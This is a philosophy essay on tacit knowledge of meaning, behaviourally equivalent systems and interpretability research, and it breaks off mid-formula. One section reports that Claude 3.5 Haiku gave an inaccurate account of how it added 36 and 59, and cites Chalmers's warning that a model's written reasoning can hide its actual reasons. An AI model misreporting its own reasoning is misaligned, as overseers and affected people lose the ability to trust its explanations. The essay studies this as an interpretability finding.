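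He also distinguished the strings of words that a grammar *weakly generates* from the structured expressions that it *strongly generates*, which linguists usually draw as trees. In *What Kinds of Creatures Are We?*, Chomsky (2013) loosely compares the strings to the theorems of an axiom system and strong generation to the proofs. Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they generate the same strings, and strongly equivalent if they also give those strings the same structures. Quine's two grammars for ABC are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

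Structure affects what speakers understand. In Chomsky's example "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", the verb closest to "instinctively" in word order is "fly", but English speakers take the sentence to be about instinctive swimming. This is because "fly" is inside the phrase "eagles that fly", so "swim" is closer in the sentence's tree structure. A grammar that put "eagles that fly" together in the wrong way could generate the same string and fail to explain this interpretation. In *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine* (2007), Chomsky argued that only the structured expressions matter for the study of human language, because they are what the mind connects with thought and, through several further steps, with sound.

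Evidence can also come from brain activity. Chomsky cites a Milan research group that gave people invented languages, some of which followed the principles he believes all human languages share. Others had rules that depended on word order alone, such as placing the negative word after the third word of the sentence. The brain's language areas responded normally only to the first kind. But Chomsky didn't think an experiment was automatically better evidence than a speaker's judgement. In some experiments, listeners who heard a click during a sentence placed it nearer to a phrase boundary than it was. According to *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)*, he regarded this mainly as a discovery about the experiment, because the linguistic evidence for the phrase boundaries was already much stronger.

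These replies meet Quine's demand for evidence where the rival grammars assign different structures. The general problem remains, because two sets of rules could assign the same structure to every sentence by different steps. Slezak (2007) finds Quine's objection again in Stephen Stich, John Searle and, decades later, Michael Devitt. The problem is especially serious for truth theories, because asking speakers what sentences mean won't distinguish theories with the same T-sentences.

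### Evans's hundred sentences

Gareth Evans proposed a different kind of evidence in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). Wright (1986) sets out Evans's example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* The example is a language with ten names ("a", "b" and so on) and ten predicates ("F", "G" and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are a hundred sentences. The name "a" refers to John, and "F" applies to whoever is bald. One truth theory for this language lists the hundred truth conditions, and another derives them from twenty-one axioms.

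| | List theory | 21-axiom theory |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | one for each sentence | ten for names, ten for predicates, one for combining them |
| How it reaches the T-sentence for "Fa" | an axiom states that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald | "a" refers to John; an object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald; a sentence is true if and only if the object its name refers to satisfies its predicate |
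| States that Evans would attribute to the speaker | 100 | 20 |
| Effect of losing one state | one sentence lost | ten sentences lost |

The two theories have the same hundred T-sentences. Evans suggested that a speaker's *tacit knowledge* of a theory consists of dispositions that correspond to its axioms. On this account, a speaker tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if she is disposed to interpret it as follows. When she hears "a" combined with a predicate, and tacitly knows the condition under which an object satisfies that predicate, she judges that the utterance is true if and only if John meets that condition. Similarly, her tacit knowledge that "F" applies to bald things is a disposition to make such judgements about sentences that combine "F" with any name she tacitly understands.

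Evans meant "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, as an underlying state that causes the judgements. A pattern of behaviour alone wouldn't distinguish the two theories, because both describe a speaker who makes the same hundred judgements. On the list theory, a hundred separate states cause the judgements. On the 21-axiom theory, two states combine to cause each judgement, one for the name and one for the predicate, and each state contributes to ten judgements.

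The theories now make different predictions about learning. Suppose we teach someone the ten sentences that contain "a" and the ten that contain "F". Since "Fa" is in both groups, she learns nineteen sentences, which together contain every word of the language. If she has one state for each word, she should be able to understand the other eighty-one sentences the first time she hears them, but if she has one state for each sentence, she will have to learn each of them separately.

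Damage provides a similar test. If an injury or illness destroys a speaker's grasp of "a", she should lose all ten sentences that contain it and keep the rest. On the list theory, each fault would affect only one sentence, just as a corrupt entry in the table program spoils only one answer. The same loss would therefore require ten separate faults that happened to affect just those sentences. Evans thought that a satisfactory neurophysiological account of how speakers understand sentences would be decisive. Wright thinks this gives neurophysiology too much authority, because we would use the evidence about learning and loss to decide which neurophysiological account to accept. Johnson and Lepore add that Evans also counted as evidence experiments on how people perceive sentence structure.

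Evans's proposal answers the milder version of Quine's challenge by showing how there could be evidence for one equivalent theory over another, but it doesn't supply that evidence for any real language. Wright observes that philosophers who construct truth theories for parts of English have relied on competent speakers' intuitions about meaning and have generally used no data about how people acquire or lose a language. If Evans is right about what makes a theory true of speakers, those philosophers have been choosing their axioms without consulting the relevant evidence.

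### Twenty axioms or twenty-one

Martin Davies discussed the example in a 1987 paper subtitled "can a 5% difference matter?" The 5% difference is between the 21-axiom theory and one with 20 axioms. In the smaller theory, each predicate's axiom covers how the predicate combines with a name, so there is no separate axiom for combining them. Its axiom for "F" is that, for any name N, "F" followed by N is true if and only if whatever N refers to is bald. The four-axiom theory of German in the previous section treated "hat ein Herz" the same way.

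Learning and loss don't readily separate these two theories, since both have one axiom for each name and one for each predicate. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains that Davies added evidence about how speakers revise what they understand. Suppose speakers begin using their sentences to talk about the past, so that "Fa" is now true if and only if John used to be bald. Changing the combining axiom in the 21-axiom theory changes the truth conditions of all hundred sentences, whereas the 20-axiom theory requires changes to all ten predicate axioms to get the same result. If a speaker who has heard the new usage only with "F" and "G" immediately extends it to the other eight predicates, that is some evidence that she has a separate state for combining words. It isn't conclusive, because she might have noticed the pattern and consciously worked out the rest.

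Davies's general requirement is that the causal structure in the speaker *mirror* the structure of the derivations in the theory. If the derivations of two T-sentences share an axiom, the causal explanations of how she understands the two sentences must share a state. In Heal's version (*Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, 1994), each proposition of the theory needs its own element inside the person, and the causal relations among these elements must duplicate the logical relations among the propositions. This requirement rules out the list theory for a speaker who stops understanding ten sentences because of a single fault in her state for "a", even though every theorem of the list theory is true of her language.

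According to *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding* (Waights Hickman, 2020), Davies identified tacit knowledge with the basis of the speaker's dispositions, not with the dispositions themselves. An example of Chomsky's supports this choice. He imagines an English speaker, Smith, who loses all ability to speak and understand because of Parkinson's disease, then recovers it when he takes the drug L-Dopa. The same drug would have restored a Japanese speaker's Japanese, and Smith recovered his English without any new experience of it, so something specific to English must have remained in his brain while he couldn't use the language.

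Davies also saw that the pattern of loss could mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes his example of a speaker who has memorized the list theory and stores its hundred theorems in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells working. We can picture one kind flowing along the rows, which correspond to names, and the other down the columns, which correspond to predicates. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses every sentence that contains a particular name, say "a", just as the 21-axiom theory predicts. But she never had a state that carried the information that "a" refers to John, only ten separate records of sentences about him.

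Davies argued that the nutrient supply isn't sensitive to the information in the cells. The difference shows up in revision. If the speaker learns that "a" now refers to Harry, she has to rewrite ten records, whereas a speaker with a state for "a" has to change only that state. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether this settles the matter, since someone might invent a mechanism that produced the right pattern of revision for equally irrelevant reasons. But such a mechanism would be harder to dismiss than the nutrients. To correct the other nine records after a change to one, it would have to replace the claim about John in each with the same claim about Harry, and it's not obvious how that differs from having information about what "a" refers to. To distinguish the two, Davies needs an account of when a state carries information, which the mirror requirement alone doesn't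 provide.

Jane Heal's example shows how easily the requirement can be met. She imagines that you carry a spare heart inside you and can consult it unknowingly. When you wonder what will happen to a man who has climbed three flights of stairs, your spare heart goes through the same exertion, and it occurs to you that his heart rate will rise to 120 beats a minute. The spare heart's size, layout and muscle resilience each affect a group of your predictions, as a separate axiom of a theory of hearts would. If one of these features changed, all the predictions that depended on it would change together. Heal concludes that, by Davies's standard, you would have a tacit theory of hearts simply because you had a heart to experiment on.

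Heal, who was writing about how people predict one another's thoughts, used the example to argue that Davies's standard blurs the difference between applying a theory of minds and using one's own mind as a model. This may not matter for explaining how you make the predictions, because a theory of hearts would correctly identify the parts of the mechanism and their effects whether or not we say you possess the theory. But satisfying the mirror requirement isn't enough to show that a person represents anything the theory states.

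### Whether speakers know the axioms

Evans himself denied that tacit knowledge is ordinary knowledge or belief. He compared a person who believes that a substance is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it. As Wright retells the example, the person may avoid the substance, keep it away from her family, give it to an enemy, or take small daily doses to build up resistance. What she does depends on her other beliefs and what she wants. The rat only avoids the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food once made it sick and it now stays away. Tacit knowledge that "a" refers to John resembles the rat's state, because its only use is to help the speaker understand sentences containing "a".

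Johnson and Lepore report a related example from Stich. Suppose you tacitly believe that a certain kind of noun phrase obeys rule R, and a wealthy linguist tells you that you will receive a million dollars if it does. Anyone who consciously believed both things would conclude that the money was coming, but you won't, because your tacit "belief" doesn't combine with your other beliefs. For such reasons, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that a speaker's relation to the axioms isn't any form of knowledge. The extra evidence about learning, loss and revision narrows the choice of theory, but it doesn't give the speaker a grasp of the theory's concepts.

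The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the problem with a cyclist rounding a corner. Equations of physics describe her movements, but she doesn't need to know them to stay upright. Searle similarly objected that if we explain speech by saying that people tacitly know a grammar, we might as well explain digestion by saying that the stomach tacitly knows which foods to accept. Johnson and Lepore give the usual answer, that understanding a language produces beliefs and digesting a meal doesn't. For example, someone who understands Italian and hears a speaker say "Sta nevicando" comes to believe that the speaker has said that it is snowing. This is a reason to explain understanding by states that carry information, but it doesn't show that the states are themselves beliefs.

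Waights Hickman defends the opposite view, that speakers know the semantic principles of their language, including many they can't put into words. When Jane says "the dinner is ready", Sally interprets her as she does because of what the words mean and how Jane has combined them. On this view, these facts are Sally's reasons for her interpretation, and nobody can respond rationally to a fact without knowing it. Waights Hickman thinks such knowledge can combine with a speaker's other beliefs and desires, as Evans required. She stresses that her view concerns what speakers know and makes no claim about the processes by which they use that knowledge.

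That restriction matters for the choice between axioms. If Sally's knowledge of her language gives her reasons and we leave the causes open, then we can't infer what she knows directly from evidence about damaged brains. Conversely, the case for one state per word doesn't depend on calling that state knowledge. A psychologist can explain why a patient has lost ten sentences at once by citing a state that the patient will never be able to use in conscious reasoning. But we can't determine from a description of such a state whether Sally was justified in taking Jane to be talking about dinner.

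### Wright's objections

Wright accepted Evans's case against treating the axioms as beliefs but found faults in the dispositions Evans proposed instead. Evans counted twenty states for a theory with twenty-one axioms. The axiom without a state is the one for combining names with predicates, and the theory can't derive any T-sentences without it. But on Evans's definitions, a speaker who tacitly knows what "a" refers to and what "F" applies to is already disposed to judge "Fa" correctly, so there is no further disposition to match the combining axiom. Davies's evidence about revision gives us a reason to attribute a further state to a speaker who reinterprets all hundred sentences at once, but Evans's definitions still leave that state out.

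The definitions are also circular. We can't say what it is to tacitly know what a name refers to without mentioning tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright concedes that we ordinarily think about words this way, since to understand a name is to be able to understand sentences containing it, provided one understands the rest. But he wants a description of a disposition to specify what it leads to and in what circumstances, and Evans's descriptions can't do that without relying on each other. A defender could define all the states together, by the pattern of judgements they jointly produce. That fits well with Davies's requirement, which compares the whole theory with the whole causal structure.

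Wright's own suggestion begins with homing pigeons. To explain how they find their way home, we might first write a program that takes in what a pigeon can sense and gives a direction to fly in. We would then find out how a pigeon's body carries out the program. Nobody would suppose that the pigeon believes the program's instructions. Wright thinks a truth theory could play the same role as the program. He suggests that philosophers could write the theory without experiments, and scientists could then investigate how speakers embody it. He sees no reason why each axiom should correspond to exactly one brain state.

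This avoids Evans's difficulties with counting states, but if axioms needn't correspond to states one to one, losing ten sentences together no longer counts so clearly in favour of the 21-axiom theory. Without some other rule for deciding which programs a brain embodies, the list theory may qualify too. Wright admitted that the idea of a system embodying information urgently needed clarification. The problem also arises for neural networks, even though researchers can alter their internal states at will and don't have to wait for an injury.

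He also asked why the axioms should be about meaning at all. Suppose the evidence shows that speakers have one state for each word. We could record this by keeping the list theory and adding notes that don't mention reference, for instance that a single brain state helps cause a speaker's understanding of every sentence that contains "a". On this view, the evidence shows only that speakers are sensitive to which words a sentence contains. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, the philosopher Alexander Miller replied that if a theory has to yield the right meanings to be acceptable, it is a theory of meaning whatever its axioms are about.

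We can give a stronger reply by adding a word to the language. Suppose it gains an eleventh predicate, "P", which applies to tall people. With one more axiom, the 21-axiom theory yields ten new T-sentences, including the theorem that "Pa" is true if and only if John is tall. The list theory and its notes yield none. From them we can infer that the state for "a" will be active when a speaker hears "Pa", but not that she will take the sentence to be about John. We could add to the note that this state makes her take sentences to be about John, but the note would then have the same role as the axiom for "a". So if the speaker really has a state for each word, the 21-axiom theory explains something that an equivalent list doesn't. Its axioms identify what her understanding depends on, and we can use them to predict how she will understand sentences that weren't in the language when we tested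 her.

But those successes don't determine the content of the axioms. If we add "and 2 + 2 = 4" to the axiom for "F", there is still one axiom for "F", it still contributes to ten sentences, and the theory makes the same predictions about which sentences a speaker will learn, lose or revise together. The same is true of a permuted theory. Such theories have the same derivational structure as the original, so they pass Davies's mirror test whenever it does. If something in the speaker's head rules them out, it must be something other than the causal pattern Evans and Davies described.

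## Same behaviour, different insides

Evans and Davies asked what could underlie a speaker's judgements about a hundred sentences. Philosophers of mind ask a similar question about all of a system's behaviour. Suppose two systems would respond in the same way to anything said to them. If one could be thinking while the other is not, an account of only their responses leaves out something basic about both.

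### Block's table of conversations

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* begins by revising this test, because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and returning stock replies, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and considers the proposal that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, and he says "capacity" so that the definition covers people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid.

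He then describes a machine that has this capacity. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues until the hour is up.

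Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but we can't tell from them how well he plays. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent even if no programmer had written the list and it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because all the machine does is look up strings.

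Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Psychologism doesn't require all intelligent beings to work the same way. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology turns out to differ from ours as one sound engineering design differs from another. He thinks denying their intelligence would be chauvinism. Psychologism rules out only some kinds of processing. Block admits he can't say exactly what the table machine lacks beyond a certain "richness", but he doesn't think he needs to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one.

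### An impossible machine

The table would have to be enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty pieces, each only a sentence or so long, and the table would need an entry for every one. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10¹⁴ entries. Block's own figure, for an hour of conversation, is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences to the hour.

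Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and one coherent counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could build the machine.

The point about explanation also holds if no one ever builds the table machine. We can usually explain a person's sensible answer by saying that she understood the question, whereas the machine would give the same answer because a programmer had anticipated the question. A complete record of the answers fits both explanations, so the record can't itself be either one.

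The size of the table does matter for what we can infer from behaviour. Since no such table fits in the universe, a system that replies sensibly to a huge range of prompts must be using some structure in them, but many different mechanisms could do this. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models aren't machines of Block's kind, because they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorize only a limited amount. A more careful sceptic says that they fill in the gaps between memorized examples and do badly on cases unlike any they were trained on. Sceptics cite tasks where a trivial change of wording makes a model's performance collapse. Millière and Buckner treat success on a test as evidence of competence that further findings can overturn, for instance if the test questions turn up in the training data.

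Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper in 1978 and suggested amending the definition instead. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the resources required. Block answered that this concedes his point, since it puts a condition on the machine's internal processing. He also thought the condition was unclear. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, humans may fail it, because our minds may only delay the explosion long enough to get by. If delaying it is enough, some trimmed-down version of the table machine may pass.

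Block also offered a machine that would escape the amendment. It calculates the path of every particle in your body, assuming Newton's physics, and so works out what your fingers would type. It solves the same equations over and over, so it avoids a combinatorial explosion. Block thought the machine was arguably unintelligent, but he admitted he had only sketched the argument. This example is less convincing than the table, because a machine that tracks every particle in your brain also tracks, in some form, how each of your thoughts leads to the next. The table contains nothing that corresponds to those thoughts.

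### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett's own view gives behaviour a much larger role. We predict what people will do by assuming that they have certain beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he asks what it takes for those beliefs to be real, starting with the simpler case of a set of printed images.

Each image has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars, and then adds random errors. Sending an image dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the errors takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. In the noisiest image, the list of errors is so long that using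 the rule doesn't make the description shorter, so by this test the bars aren't there, even though the same program produced them.

He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. The only rules are that, at every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. One could in principle use gliders and other such shapes to build a computer that can run any program. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take up about 10¹³ cells.

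Suppose this computer is playing chess against itself. We could predict its next state by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Or we could treat it as a chess player that wants to win, work out its best move, and translate that move back into a stream of gliders. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine, but a person could do it in their head. Dennett thinks we are in the same situation with other people. We can easily predict that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him, but we would have no hope of predicting it by tracing the light into his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

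Dennett's case rests on more than convenience. He considers a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a crowd in New York and a smaller one in Tokyo, because fewer passers-by there will believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour or the lettering makes much less difference than changing what the sign means to the people who read it. So describing people in terms of their beliefs identifies something we can change to get a different result. A record of inputs and outputs doesn't provide that, which is a good reason to say that his patterns explain behaviour as well as predict it. If we followed every neuron in every passer-by, we could predict the crowd and still not notice that they had all come for the same reason.

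Dennett's test is also deliberately neutral about what produces a pattern. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, which he thought of as sentences in an inner language. Dennett disagrees. He made images with almost the same bars by the opposite process, starting with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly sharpening the contrast. The two sets can be told apart on close inspection, because the edges in the second are often a dot or so out of place. But Dennett thinks that even a person who knows which process was used may reasonably describe both as bars. Similarly, a person's beliefs may be coherent without any inner list of them, just as the shape of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics although the bird doesn't store those principles anywhere.

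This neutrality has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose Brown and Jones have rival interpretations of a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, but they sometimes disagree, and on one occasion Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones can put his mistake down to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, but most of us would think Jones had missed something true about her state of mind. Dennett's view goes further than Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, since the choice of scale never affects what weather we predict.

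Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, argues that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes, and complains that Dennett avoids discussing exactly how beliefs relate to physical states. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, which measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program should be enough to interpret it that way. This would exclude fanciful cases, such as reading a game of chess into the dripping of a tap, because we would have to write the game into a long code book ourselves.

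Block's table is a harder case for Dennett. Anyone who knew Aunt Bertha could predict the machine's replies fairly well by treating it as Bertha, which takes far less work than consulting 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The pattern is therefore real by the 1991 test, even though the machine isn't intelligent by the 1978 amendment. Dennett could say that something unintelligent can have a real pattern of belief, but that makes having beliefs less significant than we thought.

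Bertha and the machine differ when we try to change a belief. If Bertha thinks cats are dirty and we persuade her otherwise, everything she says about cats may change at once. To make the same permanent change to the machine, we would have to rewrite every conversation that mentions cats. Davies used the same kind of evidence in considering how speakers revise what a name refers to.

### Interpreting from more than behaviour

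Dennett and Davidson both start from behaviour, whereas David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) starts from all the physical facts. Lewis imagines an interpreter who has to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means. She knows how Karl moves and what light and sound reach him. She also knows the state and history of every part of his body, down to the particles, and how each part would behave if others were different. Lewis wanted to know how, and how far, the physical facts determine the mental ones. He wasn't proposing a method for getting to know anyone.

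His answer relies on six principles. Karl should mostly believe and desire what we would in his place, and his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. They should include the expectations that go with speaking truthfully in his language. The rules that give his sentences their meanings should be finite and preferably simple. What he is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes, and his beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or ours.

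None of these principles mentions the brain. Lewis thought they had to come from common sense, because anyone who defined belief using specialized scientific findings would be defining something else. So it isn't obvious what the interpreter gains from knowing about Karl's insides.

Lewis (1983) gives inner states a clearer role in a later note, *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*. He considers a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state means that the number 6099241494 is in register 17. The state has that meaning because of what it causes, and what causes it, in calculators of this model. If a defect in one calculator stops the state from having its usual effects, Lewis says the number is still in register 17, because that is what the state means in the 58C generally. He thinks the same holds for people. Karl's beliefs depend on which inner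 states he is in and on what those states usually do in members of his kind.

On this view, two individuals could have the same belief and behave differently. The view also gives us a reason to deny that Block's machine has Bertha's beliefs, although Lewis doesn't discuss that case in the note. The machine's replies about cats come from separate entries that happen to agree with one another, and no state shapes them all as a belief about cats would.

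In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) adds a third starting point, the computational facts. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers can have nearly all of this data about a network, whereas nobody will ever have Lewis's data about Karl. Chalmers proposes using the network's data for "thought logging", which means building a second system that lists the first one's attitudes as they change. In his small example, the log for a chess program records that it has the goal of winning, gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, adopts the goal of making this move, and makes it.

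Chalmers argues that it isn't enough to know which concepts are active in a network. The concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active whether a system represents killing humans or not killing them. The type of attitude matters too. A system might believe that banks often deny loans to members of some group, or it might have the goal of denying them loans. We can imagine two systems, one with the belief and one with the goal, giving the same answers for a long time and then acting differently when one of them gets to decide on a loan application.

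To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers uses a broad notion of attitude that covers even a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He accepts that an account of a network's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than an account of its goals. But he thinks the algorithmic account may be too complicated for us to follow, may not explain why the system acted, and may miss generalizations. This is close to Dennett's case for the intentional stance, except that Chalmers also counts what happens inside the system as evidence for its attitudes.

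The proposal needs a theory of what gives an inner state its content, and Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete one. Most existing theories appeal to what a state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. For example, a state might represent cats because it occurs when cats are present and leads the system to respond appropriately to them. The theory would also have to account for the system's environment, since many philosophers think that what a state represents depends partly on it. Until someone supplies such a theory, two researchers could agree on every number in a network and still disagree about which desires to attribute to it.

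Researchers could still find out whether two networks that behave alike work in the same way. Williams and colleagues stress, as Marr did, that behaviour can help, but in the cases that follow, the researchers learned most by looking inside the networks.

### Two ways to add around a circle

On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. This is addition modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas trained small neural networks to add modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs, so researchers can check them all. Networks of two different designs learned the task but computed the sums differently.

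Both kinds of network place the numbers from 0 to 58 around a circle. In the method that the researchers called the Clock, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points together. By the rule

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar one for the sine, this gives the point at the sum of the two angles, as if someone had turned a clock hand by the first number and then by the second. In the Pizza method, the network finds the point halfway between the two. If the points are at angles α and β, the midpoint is

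cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets gives a direction that depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network only has to identify that line. The lines divide the circle like cuts across a pizza.

The weakness of the Pizza method is the factor at the front of the formula, which depends on the difference between the two numbers and is close to zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle. If the numbers are arranged in order around the circle, two numbers that are 29 apart have a midpoint less than 3% of the way from the centre to the edge, which gives the network a very weak signal. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

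There are no new inputs that could reveal this difference, but the networks' scores can. A network of this kind scores each of the 59 possible answers and returns the one that scores highest. The right answer's margin over the others depends on how far apart the two input numbers are with the Pizza method, but not with the Clock method. If we count the scores as part of the output, the two networks no longer match. We should also expect damage to affect them differently. A Pizza network left with a single circle should have the most trouble with numbers that are nearly opposite each other on it.

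Researchers now disagree about whether these are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the two kinds of network have internal states with the same geometry and carry out the same algorithm. There is no agreed standard for when two algorithms are the same, so the disagreement may be partly about how finely to divide them. The finding about margins holds whether the networks use one algorithm or two.

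### One skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares networks that draw pictures. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces an image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the site produced variations for them to choose from. One series of choices led to a skull, although nobody had set out to draw one. The researchers then trained a second network in the standard way, adjusting its weights little by little until it drew practically the same skull.

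Every unit inside such a network also has a value at each point, so researchers can display each unit as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, many of these pictures show sensible parts of the design, and the same computations produce the left and right sides. In the trained network, the pictures look like an irregular patchwork, and the skull's symmetry is built up piece by piece.

Changing a weight reveals the difference between the two networks. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink, while the rest of the skull stays intact. Similar changes to the trained network distort the image in ways that have little to do with its parts. The mouth weight resembles the state that Evans would attribute to a speaker for the name "a", since this single weight affects many outputs in a coordinated way.

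The hidden difference therefore affects what further training can easily turn each network into, because training makes small changes to weights, and small changes to the Picbreeder network tend to produce other plausible skulls. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the patchwork organization, and that this may make them worse at generalizing, coming up with new ideas and continuing to learn. The experiments with single weights directly support the claim about the skull networks. The claim about large models is a hypothesis, and a language model is very different from a network that draws one picture. The comparison also doesn't isolate a single cause of the difference, because the Picbreeder network had a long history of drawing other images before it drew the skull.

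### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a substitute network to trace how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two routes running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, at roughly 92. The other works out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

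When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. This correctly shows that the answer is 95, but it is a false report of what happened inside the model, where the researchers found no such sequence of steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add by a separate process during training.

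Someone who believed the model's explanation would predict its correct answers perfectly, and might not learn from its mistakes that the explanation was wrong. The two routes give the right answer only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If the estimate were 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so an observer who saw that mistake might take it as confirmation of the schoolbook account.

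The true account better explains the model's behaviour on other kinds of input. The researchers found that the model also uses its table of last digits when it hasn't been asked to add, for example when it predicts the year of a journal volume from the volume number. The schoolbook explanation gives no reason to expect a connection between that task and 36 + 59.

The case is also relevant to Chalmers's thought log. Language models often write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer, and this text looks like a ready-made log. Chalmers warns that such text is often an inaccurate record of the internal process and is likely to leave out important attitudes. The inaccuracy is harmless for 36 + 59, since anyone can check the sum. It would matter much more if a model recommended refusing someone a loan, because a sound justification could hide the actual reason for the recommendation.

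## What theories of explanation require beyond prediction

When Claude explains how it added 36 and 59, it describes the method taught in school, which gives the right answer but isn't the method it used. Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have tried to say what any explanation needs besides a correct result. Their debate began with a theory that treats explanation and prediction as nearly the same thing.

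### Deriving an event from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that a scientific explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the event to be explained. The premises must be true, the conclusion must follow logically from them, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument needs. For example, we can derive where Mars will be next month from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* traces the appeal of this view to Hempel's idea that we understand an event when we see that it was to be expected. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, said that predictions have the same structure. The argument about Mars is a prediction today, and next month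 it will explain why Mars is where it is.

Even this view requires more than correct prediction. Suppose every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald. We could correctly predict that any given member was bald, but being on the board didn't cause the baldness. Hempel contrasted this accident with the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure, which can explain why a particular gas expanded. He never found a satisfactory way to tell laws from accidents, and no later proposal has won general acceptance. Davidson relied on the same distinction when he required T-sentences to be laws.

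A flagpole and its shadow show that derivation from a genuine law isn't enough. Light travels in straight lines, so a pole of height h casts a shadow of length

s = h / tan θ

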